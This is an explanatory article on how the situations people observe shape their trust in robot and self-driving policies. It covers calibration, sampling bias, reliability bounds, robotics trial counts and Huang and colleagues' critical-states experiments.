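# How the situations people observe shape their trust in a robot policy

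## What does it mean to trust a robot policy the right amount?

People who ride in robots, supervise them or work beside them have to judge how well the robots will do their job. They base much of that judgement on the times they happened to see the robot act. Researchers in ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such judgements since the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). They call the desired outcome calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what the machine can do.

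Suppose a passenger has spent a month in a self-driving car on quiet suburban roads. The car has kept its lane and stopped at every stop sign, and the passenger now reads during trips. One evening the route crosses a railway. The passenger can keep reading, or look up and keep a foot near the brake. Nothing in the month's driving shows directly how the car handles railway crossings, but that month is nearly all the evidence the passenger has.

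Tesla drivers have faced a version of this choice. According to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025), six users of Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, told NBC News they had had problems with it at rail crossings, and the US road-safety regulator had raised the matter with Tesla. A few weeks later the regulator, NHTSA (2025), opened a broader investigation into traffic violations with the system engaged, covering an estimated 2.88 million cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relayed a driver's account of a newer version that failed to stop at an active crossing. These accounts and videos don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the crossings that the same cars handled well. But crossings make up a tiny part of most drives, and a mistake there can kill several people at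 once, as Senator Markey's office (2025) wrote to the regulator.

### States, policies and reliability

A *state* is everything about a robot's situation at one moment that bears on what it should do. For the car, that means its lane and speed, the positions of other vehicles, and the colour of the signal ahead. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In many recent robots the rule is a neural network, which engineers train rather than write line by line. A *rollout* is an unbroken recording of what the policy does from some starting state, such as a one-minute clip of the car on a motorway.

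*Reliability* is the probability that the policy acts correctly, either in a given state or on average over a stated mix of states. For a user the mix that counts is the *deployment distribution*, meaning how often each state occurs when the robot is in use. Write r(s) for the reliability in state s and d(s) for the share of the time that the robot spends in s. Average reliability is then

R = Σ d(s) × r(s), summed over all states.

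A person who knew r(s) for every state would not need to guess. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that nobody can examine what a robot would do in every state. If ten features describe a road scene and each can take only ten values, there are ten billion possible states, and checking one every second without a break would take about 317 years. A camera image has far more than ten features. A passenger also can't look inside the network and read off how the policy handles railway crossings. The car's engineers can test many more states than the passenger will ever see, but they too have only an *observed sample*, a set of states in which they have watched the policy act, and have to infer the rest.

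Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For robots, a narrower definition is easier to work with: the expectation a person forms that the robot will do the task correctly. *Reliance* is what the person does with that expectation, such as letting the car drive on or taking the wheel. Lee and See separate the attitude from the behaviour because people may trust a machine and still not use it, for instance when switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, treat trust as belonging to the person and changing with experience and circumstances, and trustworthiness as belonging to the robot and the context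 in which it works.

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See open their review with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The crew showed *overtrust*, which is trust above what the system's reliability warrants, and the mill operators showed *undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust. They define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities, and credit the idea to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994). *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) also cites Muir for the strict version, in which trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do.

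Nobody's trust matches a machine's trustworthiness exactly, so a practical definition of well-calibrated trust needs a margin. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking people's trust in AI while they use it, defines Δ as the person's trust minus the machine's estimated trustworthiness. The person overtrusts if Δ is above some threshold τ, undertrusts if it is below −τ, and is well calibrated if it is in between. Designers choose τ, and they should make it smaller where the risks are higher.

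One gap for the whole system can hide a good deal, however. Suppose that 90% of the states our car meets are ordinary road and 10% are crossings (far too many, but it keeps the sums easy). The car acts correctly in 98% of the former and 68% of the latter. Three passengers hold these expectations:

| | Ordinary road | Crossings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 98% | 68% | 95% |
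| Ana's trust | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ben's trust | 78% | 48% | 75% |
| Chloe's trust | 98% | 68% | 95% |

Ana's average trust is exactly right. She undertrusts the car by 3 points on ordinary road and overtrusts it by 27 at crossings, but ordinary road is nine times as common, so the two cancel out. Suppose each passenger takes over whenever their trust drops below 90%. In 1,000 states, the car makes 50 errors if left to itself, 32 of them at the 100 crossings. Ana never takes over, so all 50 occur. Ben correctly trusts the car 30 points less at crossings than on ordinary road, but he trusts it too little everywhere, so he drives the whole way himself. Chloe takes over only at crossings. If she makes no mistakes there, 18 errors remain.

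Ana's trust lacks *resolution*, the degree to which trust separates different levels of capability. Lee and See take the notion from Cohen and colleagues (1998) and describe poor resolution as a wide range of capability that maps onto a narrow range of trust. They also use the term *specificity* for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. When a policy's reliability depends on the state, both resolution and specificity require trust to rise and fall with r(s). Calibrated trust in the full sense therefore requires average trust to equal R, which is calibration in the narrow sense, and trust to follow reliability from one kind of state to another, which is resolution. Ana meets only the first requirement, and Ben meets only the second.

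If Ana has heard only that the car gets it right 95% of the time, she has no grounds for a different figure at crossings, so her mistake need not be careless. Averages can also conceal real differences between policies. Huang and colleagues trained two policies for a driving simulator that crashed about equally often, once in 700 time steps and once in 640, yet the slightly worse one failed in some simple traffic scenes that the other handled. The stakes also differ between states. Drifting a little to the left hardly matters on an empty motorway, but if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once. Huang and colleagues call the second situation a *critical state*, one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. A passenger's misjudgement of 27 points matters much more there.

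Some researchers think the notion of calibration is applied too widely. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that it presupposes someone who can say which outputs are correct, and a benchmark that doesn't change while the person uses the system. They imagine a hiker who asks a program for the shorter of two paths, gets the right answer, follows it and is injured in a storm because the path has no trees for shelter. The hiker was right to trust the answer, but that tells us little about whether the decision was good. The objection has limited force for a car at a railway crossing with a train coming, where no one disputes what the car should do. It applies more to a household robot told to tidy a room, since two family members may disagree about what tidy means, and one of them may change their mind on seeing the result. Someone then has to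 set a standard of success before it makes sense to call anyone's trust too high.

### Ways of measuring trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask participants to mark on a scale how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the robot". Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found that many used established questionnaires, while others used single improvised questions. A rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular probability, so researchers cannot subtract the robot's reliability from it. In the surveyed publications, researchers therefore most often checked whether people rated a more reliable system above a less reliable one. This test is relative, as Wischnewski and colleagues note, so people can pass it and still overtrust both systems. Asking people which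 of two robots they would rather use has the same limit. Other researchers measure how much ratings change when reliability changes, which comes closer to measuring resolution, though ratings can also change too much.

A bet can measure trust against a known probability, with money at stake. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm tasked with putting a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a fair coin. Someone who only wants to keep the money should pick the robot if they think its chance of success is at least 50%. Because a person who gives the robot a 55% chance makes the same bet as one who gives it 99%, the researchers also asked how confident people were in their choice. For a car at a crossing, a lottery that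 wins at least 99 times in 100 would be a better comparison than a coin.

A bet also depends on what the person counts as success. In one of the videos, the arm picked up a reusable thermos flask instead of the bottle and dropped it in the bin, and 42% of the participants who saw the video counted this as a success. Their later bets could be sensible given what they believed they had seen.

Decisions to take control come closest to the passenger's problem. Huang and colleagues showed people individual states and asked whether they would take over from the policy in each, so the researchers could see whether trust varied in the right places. When researchers can work out the best amount of reliance, they can also tell whether people rely on the automation too much or too little. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and others in which people searched images for dangerous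 vehicles, by hand or with an automated aid, and earned credit for speed and accuracy. The experimenters could use the aid's reliability to set an ideal number of images to hand over, so that 18 would count as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. Handing over a task is probably a better sign of trust than not intervening. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a guide to such methods, explains that someone who delegates must trust the automation above their own ability, while someone who does not intervene may just be passive.

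People's reported trust in automation often doesn't match how much they use it. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and later evidence suggests the link is fairly weak. In *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Patton and Wickens reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley had 17 military aviators perform simulated flight tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Workload and the kind of task predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but their reported trust did not. With 17 people the study could easily have missed a modest link, but *Humans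 vs. Robots* (2026) also found no relation between people's trust scores and their use of a robot's pointing cues. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites some work that found a strong relationship and some that found none.

People's trust ratings could differ from their reliance on a robot for several reasons. Reliance tends to have a threshold. If a driver lets go of the wheel only when her trust is above 90%, an increase from 70% to 85% will change her ratings but not her behaviour. People also compare the robot's skill with their own and consider the downsides of taking over. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that someone may hand work to a machine just to reduce their workload. Conversely, in a study with the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues found that almost half of the people who had watched the policy act correctly in similar states would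 still take over at a decisive moment, perhaps because doing so had no downside for them. So applying a result about ratings to behaviour requires further evidence, and a driver who takes the wheel has not necessarily lost trust in the car.

Asking people more questions about their trust may not help much. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each case, they answered separate questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, but they had trouble telling the three apart.

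In the same experiment, everyone judged the same AI system, but each person saw only one of five sets of 15 cases. The set explained substantially more of the variation in calibration than anything the researchers had told people beforehand. Some of this may be arithmetic, because the system's accuracy and the benchmark both differed between the sets. A robot's passengers also see only some of the situations its policy can face. With the policy fixed, so that r(s) does not change in any state, one passenger might see a month of quiet roads and another a month of level crossings in the rain. How much would their trust differ, and would either of them allow for the states they never saw?

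## How can a sample of situations misstate a policy's reliability?

Even if a passenger notices every state the car encounters, recognises every failure and makes no arithmetic mistakes, her estimate of the car's reliability can still be far off, because she sees only what the car happened to do while she was watching. Real passengers also get bored, forget things and tend to neglect rare events, but those weaknesses are separate from the limits of the sample itself.

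Suppose her car is running one of two policies, A or B. In use, 99% of states are routine, and both policies fail in 0.1% of them. The other 1% are critical states, such as a crossing with a train coming. There A fails 5% of the time and B 40%. The overall failure rates are

A: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

B: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 0.50%

### The wrong mix of states

Let f(s) be the probability that the policy fails in state s, which is 1 − r(s), and let p(s) be the deployment distribution (d(s) in the earlier formula). The true failure rate is then Σ p(s) f(s). The passenger, however, meets states with frequencies q(s), which depend on where and when she travels. The failure rate she observes will on average be Σ q(s) f(s). Subtract the first sum from the second to get the bias:

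bias = Σ (q(s) − p(s)) f(s), summed over all states.

The error in her estimate of the policy's failure rate is the sum, over all states, of how much too often she sees each state multiplied by how often the policy fails there. The policy looks worse than it is if she sees failure-prone states too often, and better if she sees them too rarely. The excesses and shortfalls in q(s) add up to zero, so a distorted mix of states doesn't bias her estimate when the policy fails equally often in all of them. For example, meeting twice the usual number of red lorries won't mislead a passenger about a car's reliability unless the car handles red lorries unusually well or badly.

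If the passenger meets only routine states, the bias in her estimate of policy B's failure rate is (1 − 0.99) × 0.1% + (0 − 0.01) × 40%, or about −0.4 percentage points. She observes a failure rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is about 0.5%. She would also observe 0.1% for policy A, so she could not tell from the failure rate which policy she had, however long she rode.

Now suppose she watches only critical states, perhaps in a video of the car's hardest moments. For B, the bias is (0 − 0.99) × 0.1% + (1 − 0.01) × 40%, or about +39.5 points. If she takes those states as typical, she will put B's overall failure rate near 40%, which is 80 times the true rate. She will put A's at 5%, although A fails in only about one state in 670. She will rank the two policies correctly, but she may well refuse to ride with either.

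### Too few states, and averages that hide failures

A sample can have the right mix of states and still be too small. If the passenger sees 50 states drawn at random from the deployment distribution, an average of 0.5 will be critical, and there is a 61% chance that none will be. A sample with zero or one critical state is representative, since that is as close to 1% as she can get with 50 states, but it contains almost no evidence about the states in which A and B differ. The table gives the chance that each policy gets through various samples without a failure, and the failure rate she would observe if she kept sampling the same way.

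| Observed sample | A looks flawless | B looks flawless | Long-run rate, A | Long-run rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random states | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| 50 routine states | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 critical states | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5% | 40% |

If she starts out thinking A and B equally likely, seeing 50 random states without a failure should raise her probability that she has A to only 54%, while seeing ten critical states without a failure should raise it to 99%. By a standard sample-size calculation, she would need about 4,100 random states from each policy, or about 20 critical ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

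Collecting more states fixes the problem of a small sample but doesn't correct a wrong mix, because the bias formula doesn't contain the sample size. A third fault can remain even when the sample is huge and the mix is right, because a correct average may not show which states the policy fails in, as with Ana's 95%. Suppose policy C fails in 0.5% of states of every kind, so its average equals B's. A driver who takes over in all critical states prevents four-fifths of B's failures but only one in a hundred of C's. Without takeovers, if a failure in a critical state does 100 times as much damage as one in a routine state, B does about 40 times as much damage as C.

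### What a clean record can establish

When the passenger has seen no failures, she can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is F, the chance of n states in a row without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, she can rule out any F that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives F ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

After 50 clean states, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%. That is 12 times B's actual rate and 40 times A's, so she could have seen this record with either policy or with a much worse one. To rule out B's rate of 0.5%, she would need about 600 clean states, and A would get through that many without a failure only 41% of the time. For very small samples, the exact equation is better than the shortcut. It gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate in critical states after ten clean ones,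 which is low enough to exclude B.

The bound assumes that states are drawn independently and from the deployment distribution, and a passenger's experience rarely meets either condition. Suppose her 50 states come from five video clips, ten from each, and the states within a clip always turn out alike because the road and the light hardly change. She then has five independent observations instead of 50, and the upper limit rises from 6% to 45%.

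If the observed situations come from a different distribution than the one the policy will face in use, the bound on its failure rate applies only to the observed distribution. A month of suburban driving without failures bounds the failure rate only in the suburbs. Suppose an observer has seen enough routine states to know that the policy fails in 0.1% of them, but has never seen a critical state. Even if someone tells her that critical states make up 1% of use, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the rate in critical states could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

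### Reweighting

A viewer who knows that she has seen an unusual mix of states can correct for it. She estimates the failure rate for each kind of state and weights it by p(s), that kind's share of use. The viewer who saw B fail in 40% of critical states should multiply that by 0.01, which gives 0.4%. If she also knows that B fails in 0.1% of routine states, she adds 0.99 × 0.1% and gets the correct overall rate of 0.5%. If she knows nothing about routine states, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%.

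Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use the general form of this correction, called importance sampling. A tester picks states with frequencies q(s) and multiplies each observed failure by p(s)/q(s). The average of these weighted results is correct in expectation, because

Σ q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × f(s) = Σ p(s) f(s).

This works only if q(s) is above zero for every state that occurs in use and in which the policy can fail, because no weight can make up for a state the tester never tries.

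Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be noisy. Suppose a tester tries B in 25 critical and 25 routine states and sees ten failures, all in critical states, for a raw failure rate of 20%. Each critical state has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 0.4%, close to the truth. But each routine state has a weight of 1.98, so a single failure there would have raised the estimate to 4.4%. Uesato and colleagues prove that the noise is smallest when testers choose states in proportion to p(s) × √f(s). For policy B, that means making about one test state in six critical, instead of one in 100.

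Testers don't know f(s) in advance, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often. In one task, the agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. A typical agent fell about once in 110,000 random attempts, so someone could watch it for weeks and conclude that it never falls. When the researchers started it in the positions that the network rated most dangerous, they found a fall after about 33 attempts. The method depends on the final agent failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures, which testers can't assume.

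Calculating the weights also requires a good estimate of p(s). If our viewer believes that critical states make up 2% of use instead of 1%, her corrected figure for B is 0.9%, nearly double the true value. This is a serious difficulty for driving, because the states that matter most have the least data on how often they occur. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulated test of crash rates in which other road users behave as they do in recorded traffic. Dangerous events are so rare in these recordings that the simulation may produce them too often or too rarely. The researchers therefore adjust the probability of each kind of human error until the simulated mix of crashes matches real crash statistics. They have to assume that doubling how often an error occurs also doubles the crashes it causes.

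### Driving enough miles

The best-known application of the clean-record bound is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. With the bound applied to miles instead of states, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

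That mileage is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. More common events require much less driving, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety in terms of deaths by test-driving before release.

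Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, has nearly reached the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and states that this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The evidence is strong for serious injuries and deaths together. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused either, where human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Kalra and Paddock's largest figures are for small improvements, and a 95% reduction can be detected after far fewer miles than a 20% reduction.

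Waymo's comparison also uses reweighting. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, and robotaxis go where their customers want to go, so Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rate in each area by the miles Waymo's cars drive there. Crashes are also more common late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

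Weighting the data cannot make up for places where the cars have not driven. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's miles come only from urban roads that the company mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. So the figures are good evidence about Waymo's current service but weak evidence about how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter. Waymo also pools miles from successive versions of its software and hardware, so f(s) has changed as the sample has grown. If Waymo counted only the latest version, it would be judging a single policy, but with many fewer miles.

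### How robotics researchers choose their trials

Robot arms drop cups far more often than cars kill people, so we can learn a good deal about an arm's reliability from a few hundred trials. Most papers report far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robots that learn to handle objects with multi-fingered hands. Of the 89 that report tests on a real robot, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that state a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. Newer papers are somewhat more likely to state a number, but the numbers haven't grown since 2024.

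A policy's success rate over ten trials can be far from its true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests each method ten times per task, lists the 95% confidence interval for every possible result. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and zero successes with one as high as 28%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials only support a lower limit of 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. Comparing policies is harder still, since distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, according to the same survey.

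Many researchers limit their claims for this reason. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and warns that a success rate near 50% on a single task is uncertain by about 30 points either way. It therefore compares policies on their scores across all tasks, which are much more precise, and recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about any one task. Abuelsamen also calculates that about 100 trials bring the uncertainty down to ten points. He proposes 57 matched pairs of trials to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points, with both policies in each pair starting from the same arrangement of objects.

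Some teams choose the number of trials by convention. Abuelsamen describes a robot-learning team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition, without deriving either figure. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows that team's rules for reporting results. In its real-world tests, an operator resets and randomises the scene before every attempt, so it is reasonable to treat the attempts as independent. Simulated trials take less effort, so teams run more of them. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses between 50 and 500 episodes per task or group of tasks, but gives no confidence intervals for the averages in its benchmark tables.

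Researchers can also learn more from each trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test, which lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and extends it to scores that give partial credit. In one case that Abuelsamen cites, establishing a difference took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring but 18 with partial credit.

Observations are harder to keep independent when nobody resets the scene between them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, a robot does one job after another, and a part left in the wrong place can spoil the next. The paper therefore warns against counting jobs as separate observations and recommends either counting whole runs or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

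All these calculations address sample size and leave the researcher to choose the mix of situations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines its target as a policy's average score over environments drawn independently from a chosen distribution. A laboratory testing a household robot has to guess this distribution, because kitchens differ and the robot may not be in use yet. The guess matters because performance can depend heavily on the scene. Abuelsamen reports that on one benchmark, success rates fell by between a third and a half when researchers changed a single factor in the scene, and by more than three-quarters when they changed all the factors together. On another benchmark, the policy that did best under the original conditions was no longer the best after a combined change. Real policies may therefore change order when a viewer sees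 only critical states, even though policies A and B did not.

A test can also include too few objects. If a robot makes 100 attempts to pick up one mug, its makers learn how reliably it picks up that mug, but not much about how it would do with others. Of the 40 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that report how many new objects they tested a policy on, half used ten or fewer. He calculates that estimating a policy's reliability on new objects in general to within ten percentage points requires 93 objects, however often the robot tries each one.

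Whatever the mix of situations tested, most papers reduce the results to one number per task. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the task success rate (successful attempts divided by all attempts) as the most common measure for general-purpose robot policies, and say researchers often overemphasise it. Papers less often describe how the robot failed. Someone who reads that a robot puts cups on a shelf with 80% success cannot tell whether it drops one cup in five at random or drops every glass cup.

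## Do people's judgements change with the states they are shown?

A skewed sample of a policy's behaviour misleads people only if they base their judgement on it. Someone might instead decide how far to trust a self-driving car from the maker's name or a general feeling about machines, whatever clips she had watched. To find out how much the clips matter, researchers have to keep the policy the same and vary the states in which people see it act. Huang and colleagues did this in two online experiments in 2018, and few later studies have tested the question as directly.

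People usually learn about a robot from whatever situations it happens to meet, which Huang (2019) calls passive familiarisation in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*. A passenger in an automated car may need hours or days to learn what it can handle, and until then she relies on a poor picture of it. Pagliarani and colleagues (2026) describe much the same process in drivers of partly automated cars, who discover the limits by watching the car fail in their first few drives. Huang and her co-authors proposed to speed up familiarisation by showing people a few critical states before they start.

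### How to find critical states

Someone has to pick those states out of the thousands a robot passes through, and the researchers wanted a program to do it. Their policies came from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, collects a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones, and gradually changes its policy to collect more. A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s. A state counts as critical if its best action is worth much more than an average one:

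max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the mean run over all possible actions and t is a threshold that the researchers choose. The mean is what the policy could expect from picking an action at random, so the difference measures what it would lose by acting carelessly. Suppose our car can brake, hold its speed or speed up. On an empty road the three actions might have Q-values of 88, 90 and 86, and the best beats the mean by only 2. With a train coming, the values might be 90, −60 and −90, and the difference is 110.

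Some policies come without Q-values, so the paper also gives a definition that needs only the policy's choices. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The state is critical if

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t, summed over all actions.

H is the *entropy* of the policy's choice. It is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and close to zero when the policy nearly always picks the same one. A car that chose equally among its three actions on the empty road would have an entropy of 1.10. If it braked for the train 98% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two actions, its entropy at the crossing would be 0.11.

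The entropy rule fails for many ordinary policies, because training that rewards only results can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even where the choice doesn't affect the result. Every state would then look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still performing well, so it learns to favor particular actions only where the choice matters. They still found Q-values more reliable in practice, because a policy can sometimes exploit quirks of the simulator to look more random than it is.

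The most critical states tend to resemble one another, so a list of the top ten might show the same near-collision ten times. For their driving experiment, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They grouped these into ten clusters by comparing the output of the network's last hidden layer, which is roughly its internal summary of the scene. Participants saw the most critical state from each cluster. This gives variety, but viewers can't tell whether the car meets a given kind of state every minute or once a week.

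The argument for showing so few states is that a supervisor needs only simple rules. She can leave the robot alone if a situation looks unimportant, or if it looks important and she has seen the policy handle one like it. If it looks important and nothing like it was among the examples, she should take over at once, because the policy apparently does not treat such states as critical. This last rule is demanding because she has to notice that something is missing from the examples and treat that as a warning.

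### Pong: wrong moves and missing states

The researchers first checked how people react to different faults in a set of critical states. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge policies for Pong. In this video game, two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball. A paddle must move the right way immediately when the ball is about to arrive, but where it goes hardly matters while the ball is flying away. Participants said in which of six scenes a particular move was essential, and they agreed on only two. They then learned something about a policy and said whether they would take control from the policy in each scene.

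One group read only that the policy won in 95% of cases. Each of the other five groups saw a set of states that the policy supposedly treated as critical. The researchers composed these sets by hand so that each had at most one fault. One set had no faults. Two contained false alarms, in which the policy treated an unimportant state as critical, and these were milder in one set than in the other.

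| Fault in the set | Ratings, compared with the faultless set | Taking control, compared with the faultless set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong move in a critical state | Less trust, less willingness to deploy the robot, more sense that it needs help (p < 0.0001 for each) | More often in one critical scene (p = 0.05) and in one that was barely critical (p < 0.01) |
| Unimportant state treated as critical | No significant difference | Slightly more often (p = 0.11) |
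| Critical state missing | No significant difference | Slightly more often (p = 0.11) |

Seeing a single wrong move sharply reduced people's trust in the policy, even in a scene where little was at stake. Leaving out a state had no such effect. People in that group saw the policy return one ball correctly but saw no example of a ball coming from above. The researchers meant this omission to hint that the policy would miss such balls, but most people apparently did not infer this. Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt and assumed it could return those balls too.

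Some of this difference is reasonable. A gap is a warning only if the examples would probably have included the state had the policy recognised it. Suppose there are 20 kinds of critical state, and a driver sees ten kinds picked at random from those her car recognises. She starts out thinking it equally likely that the car recognises all 20 or all except railway crossings. Crossings will be missing from her ten half the time if the car recognises them, and always if it doesn't. So when she sees no crossing, she should lower her probability that the car recognises them from 50% to 33%. A clip of the car ignoring a crossing signal would be much stronger evidence. But 33% is still much too low for her to keep reading as the train approaches, and a supervisor who doesn't notice the gap gets no warning.

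The experiment also cannot show that people never notice gaps. The 72 people were split into six groups of about 12, so a single person could move a group's percentage by eight points. If 5 people out of 12 take control, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 72%. Only large effects, such as the effect of a wrong move, can be detected with groups this small. The same caution applies to the finding that people who saw the faultless set still took control in nearly half of cases, though they tended to do so less than people who had only read the 95% figure.

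### Driving: critical states, random states or a minute of video

For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two real policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway, seen from above. The better policy was trained for 10,000 rounds and the worse one for 3,000. Sixty people took part in three groups: one saw each policy act in its ten critical states, another saw it act in random states, and the third watched a one-minute rollout. The random states and the rollout represented what a user would happen to see in everyday use. Everyone judged both policies, so the researchers could check whether people told them apart.

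People who had seen critical states leaned towards the better policy on all five statements they rated, including "I trust this robot". Those who had watched the rollout leaned the same way, but less consistently. Those who had seen random states rated the two policies about the same, and the researchers concluded that this group's trust was incorrectly calibrated.

The statistical evidence behind these ratings is weak. For the statement about trust, the researchers tested whether the difference between the two policies' ratings depended on what people had seen, and got p = 0.1. If the kind of exposure made no difference, chance would still produce a pattern this uneven about one time in ten. A follow-up test of whether the critical-states group preferred the better policy was also not significant. However, when the researchers asked that group alone whether they agreed with the robot about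 which states were crucial, their agreement differed clearly between the policies (p = 0.01).

Participants also looked at nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take control from each policy. The result was stronger on this measure. People who had seen critical states rated themselves more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not rate the policies significantly differently. The difference between the policies' ratings varied significantly across the three groups (p = 0.005).

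That figure probably overstates the evidence. Sixty people answered about two policies in seven critical scenes, giving 840 answers, and the published test has 777 degrees of freedom because it treats every answer as a separate observation. The analysis allows for some people being readier than others to take over from any car. It does not allow for a person who dislikes one policy and therefore gives it high takeover scores in all seven scenes, so it counts one opinion as seven observations. An analysis with one average per person and policy would have had 57 degrees of freedom, like the test on rated trust, and might have given a larger p-value.

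It is also unclear what the critical-states group was responding to. The researchers point to two visible flaws in the worse policy's ten states. Two of the states were false alarms, and the driving situations were simpler on average. Yet false alarms had no significant effect on trust ratings in Pong. People may have reacted to the simplicity of the scenes, or false alarms may be easier to recognise in driving than in Pong.

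### Were the viewers of random states wrong?

Although one policy was better, rating the two alike was very nearly correct on average reliability, because their crash rates, given earlier, differed by only 9%. Over 10,000 time steps, the better policy would be expected to crash about 14.3 times and the worse one about 15.6 times. By the same kind of sample-size calculation as before, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 1.3 million time steps from each policy. Someone who sees ten random states has a 1.4% chance of seeing the better policy crash and a 1.6% chance of seeing the worse one crash, so equal ratings were also the only ones that the random states could justify.

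The crash rates may understate the difference in skill, though. The simulated car could steer but not brake, and all the other traffic was slower, so it often got into situations where no policy could avoid a crash. If one crash per 1,000 time steps was unavoidable for both policies, the better policy would have caused 0.43 avoidable crashes in that time and the worse one 0.56, which is 31% more. This distinction might matter to an engineer deciding which policy to develop further, but it would not matter to a passenger, since an unavoidable crash does just as much harm.

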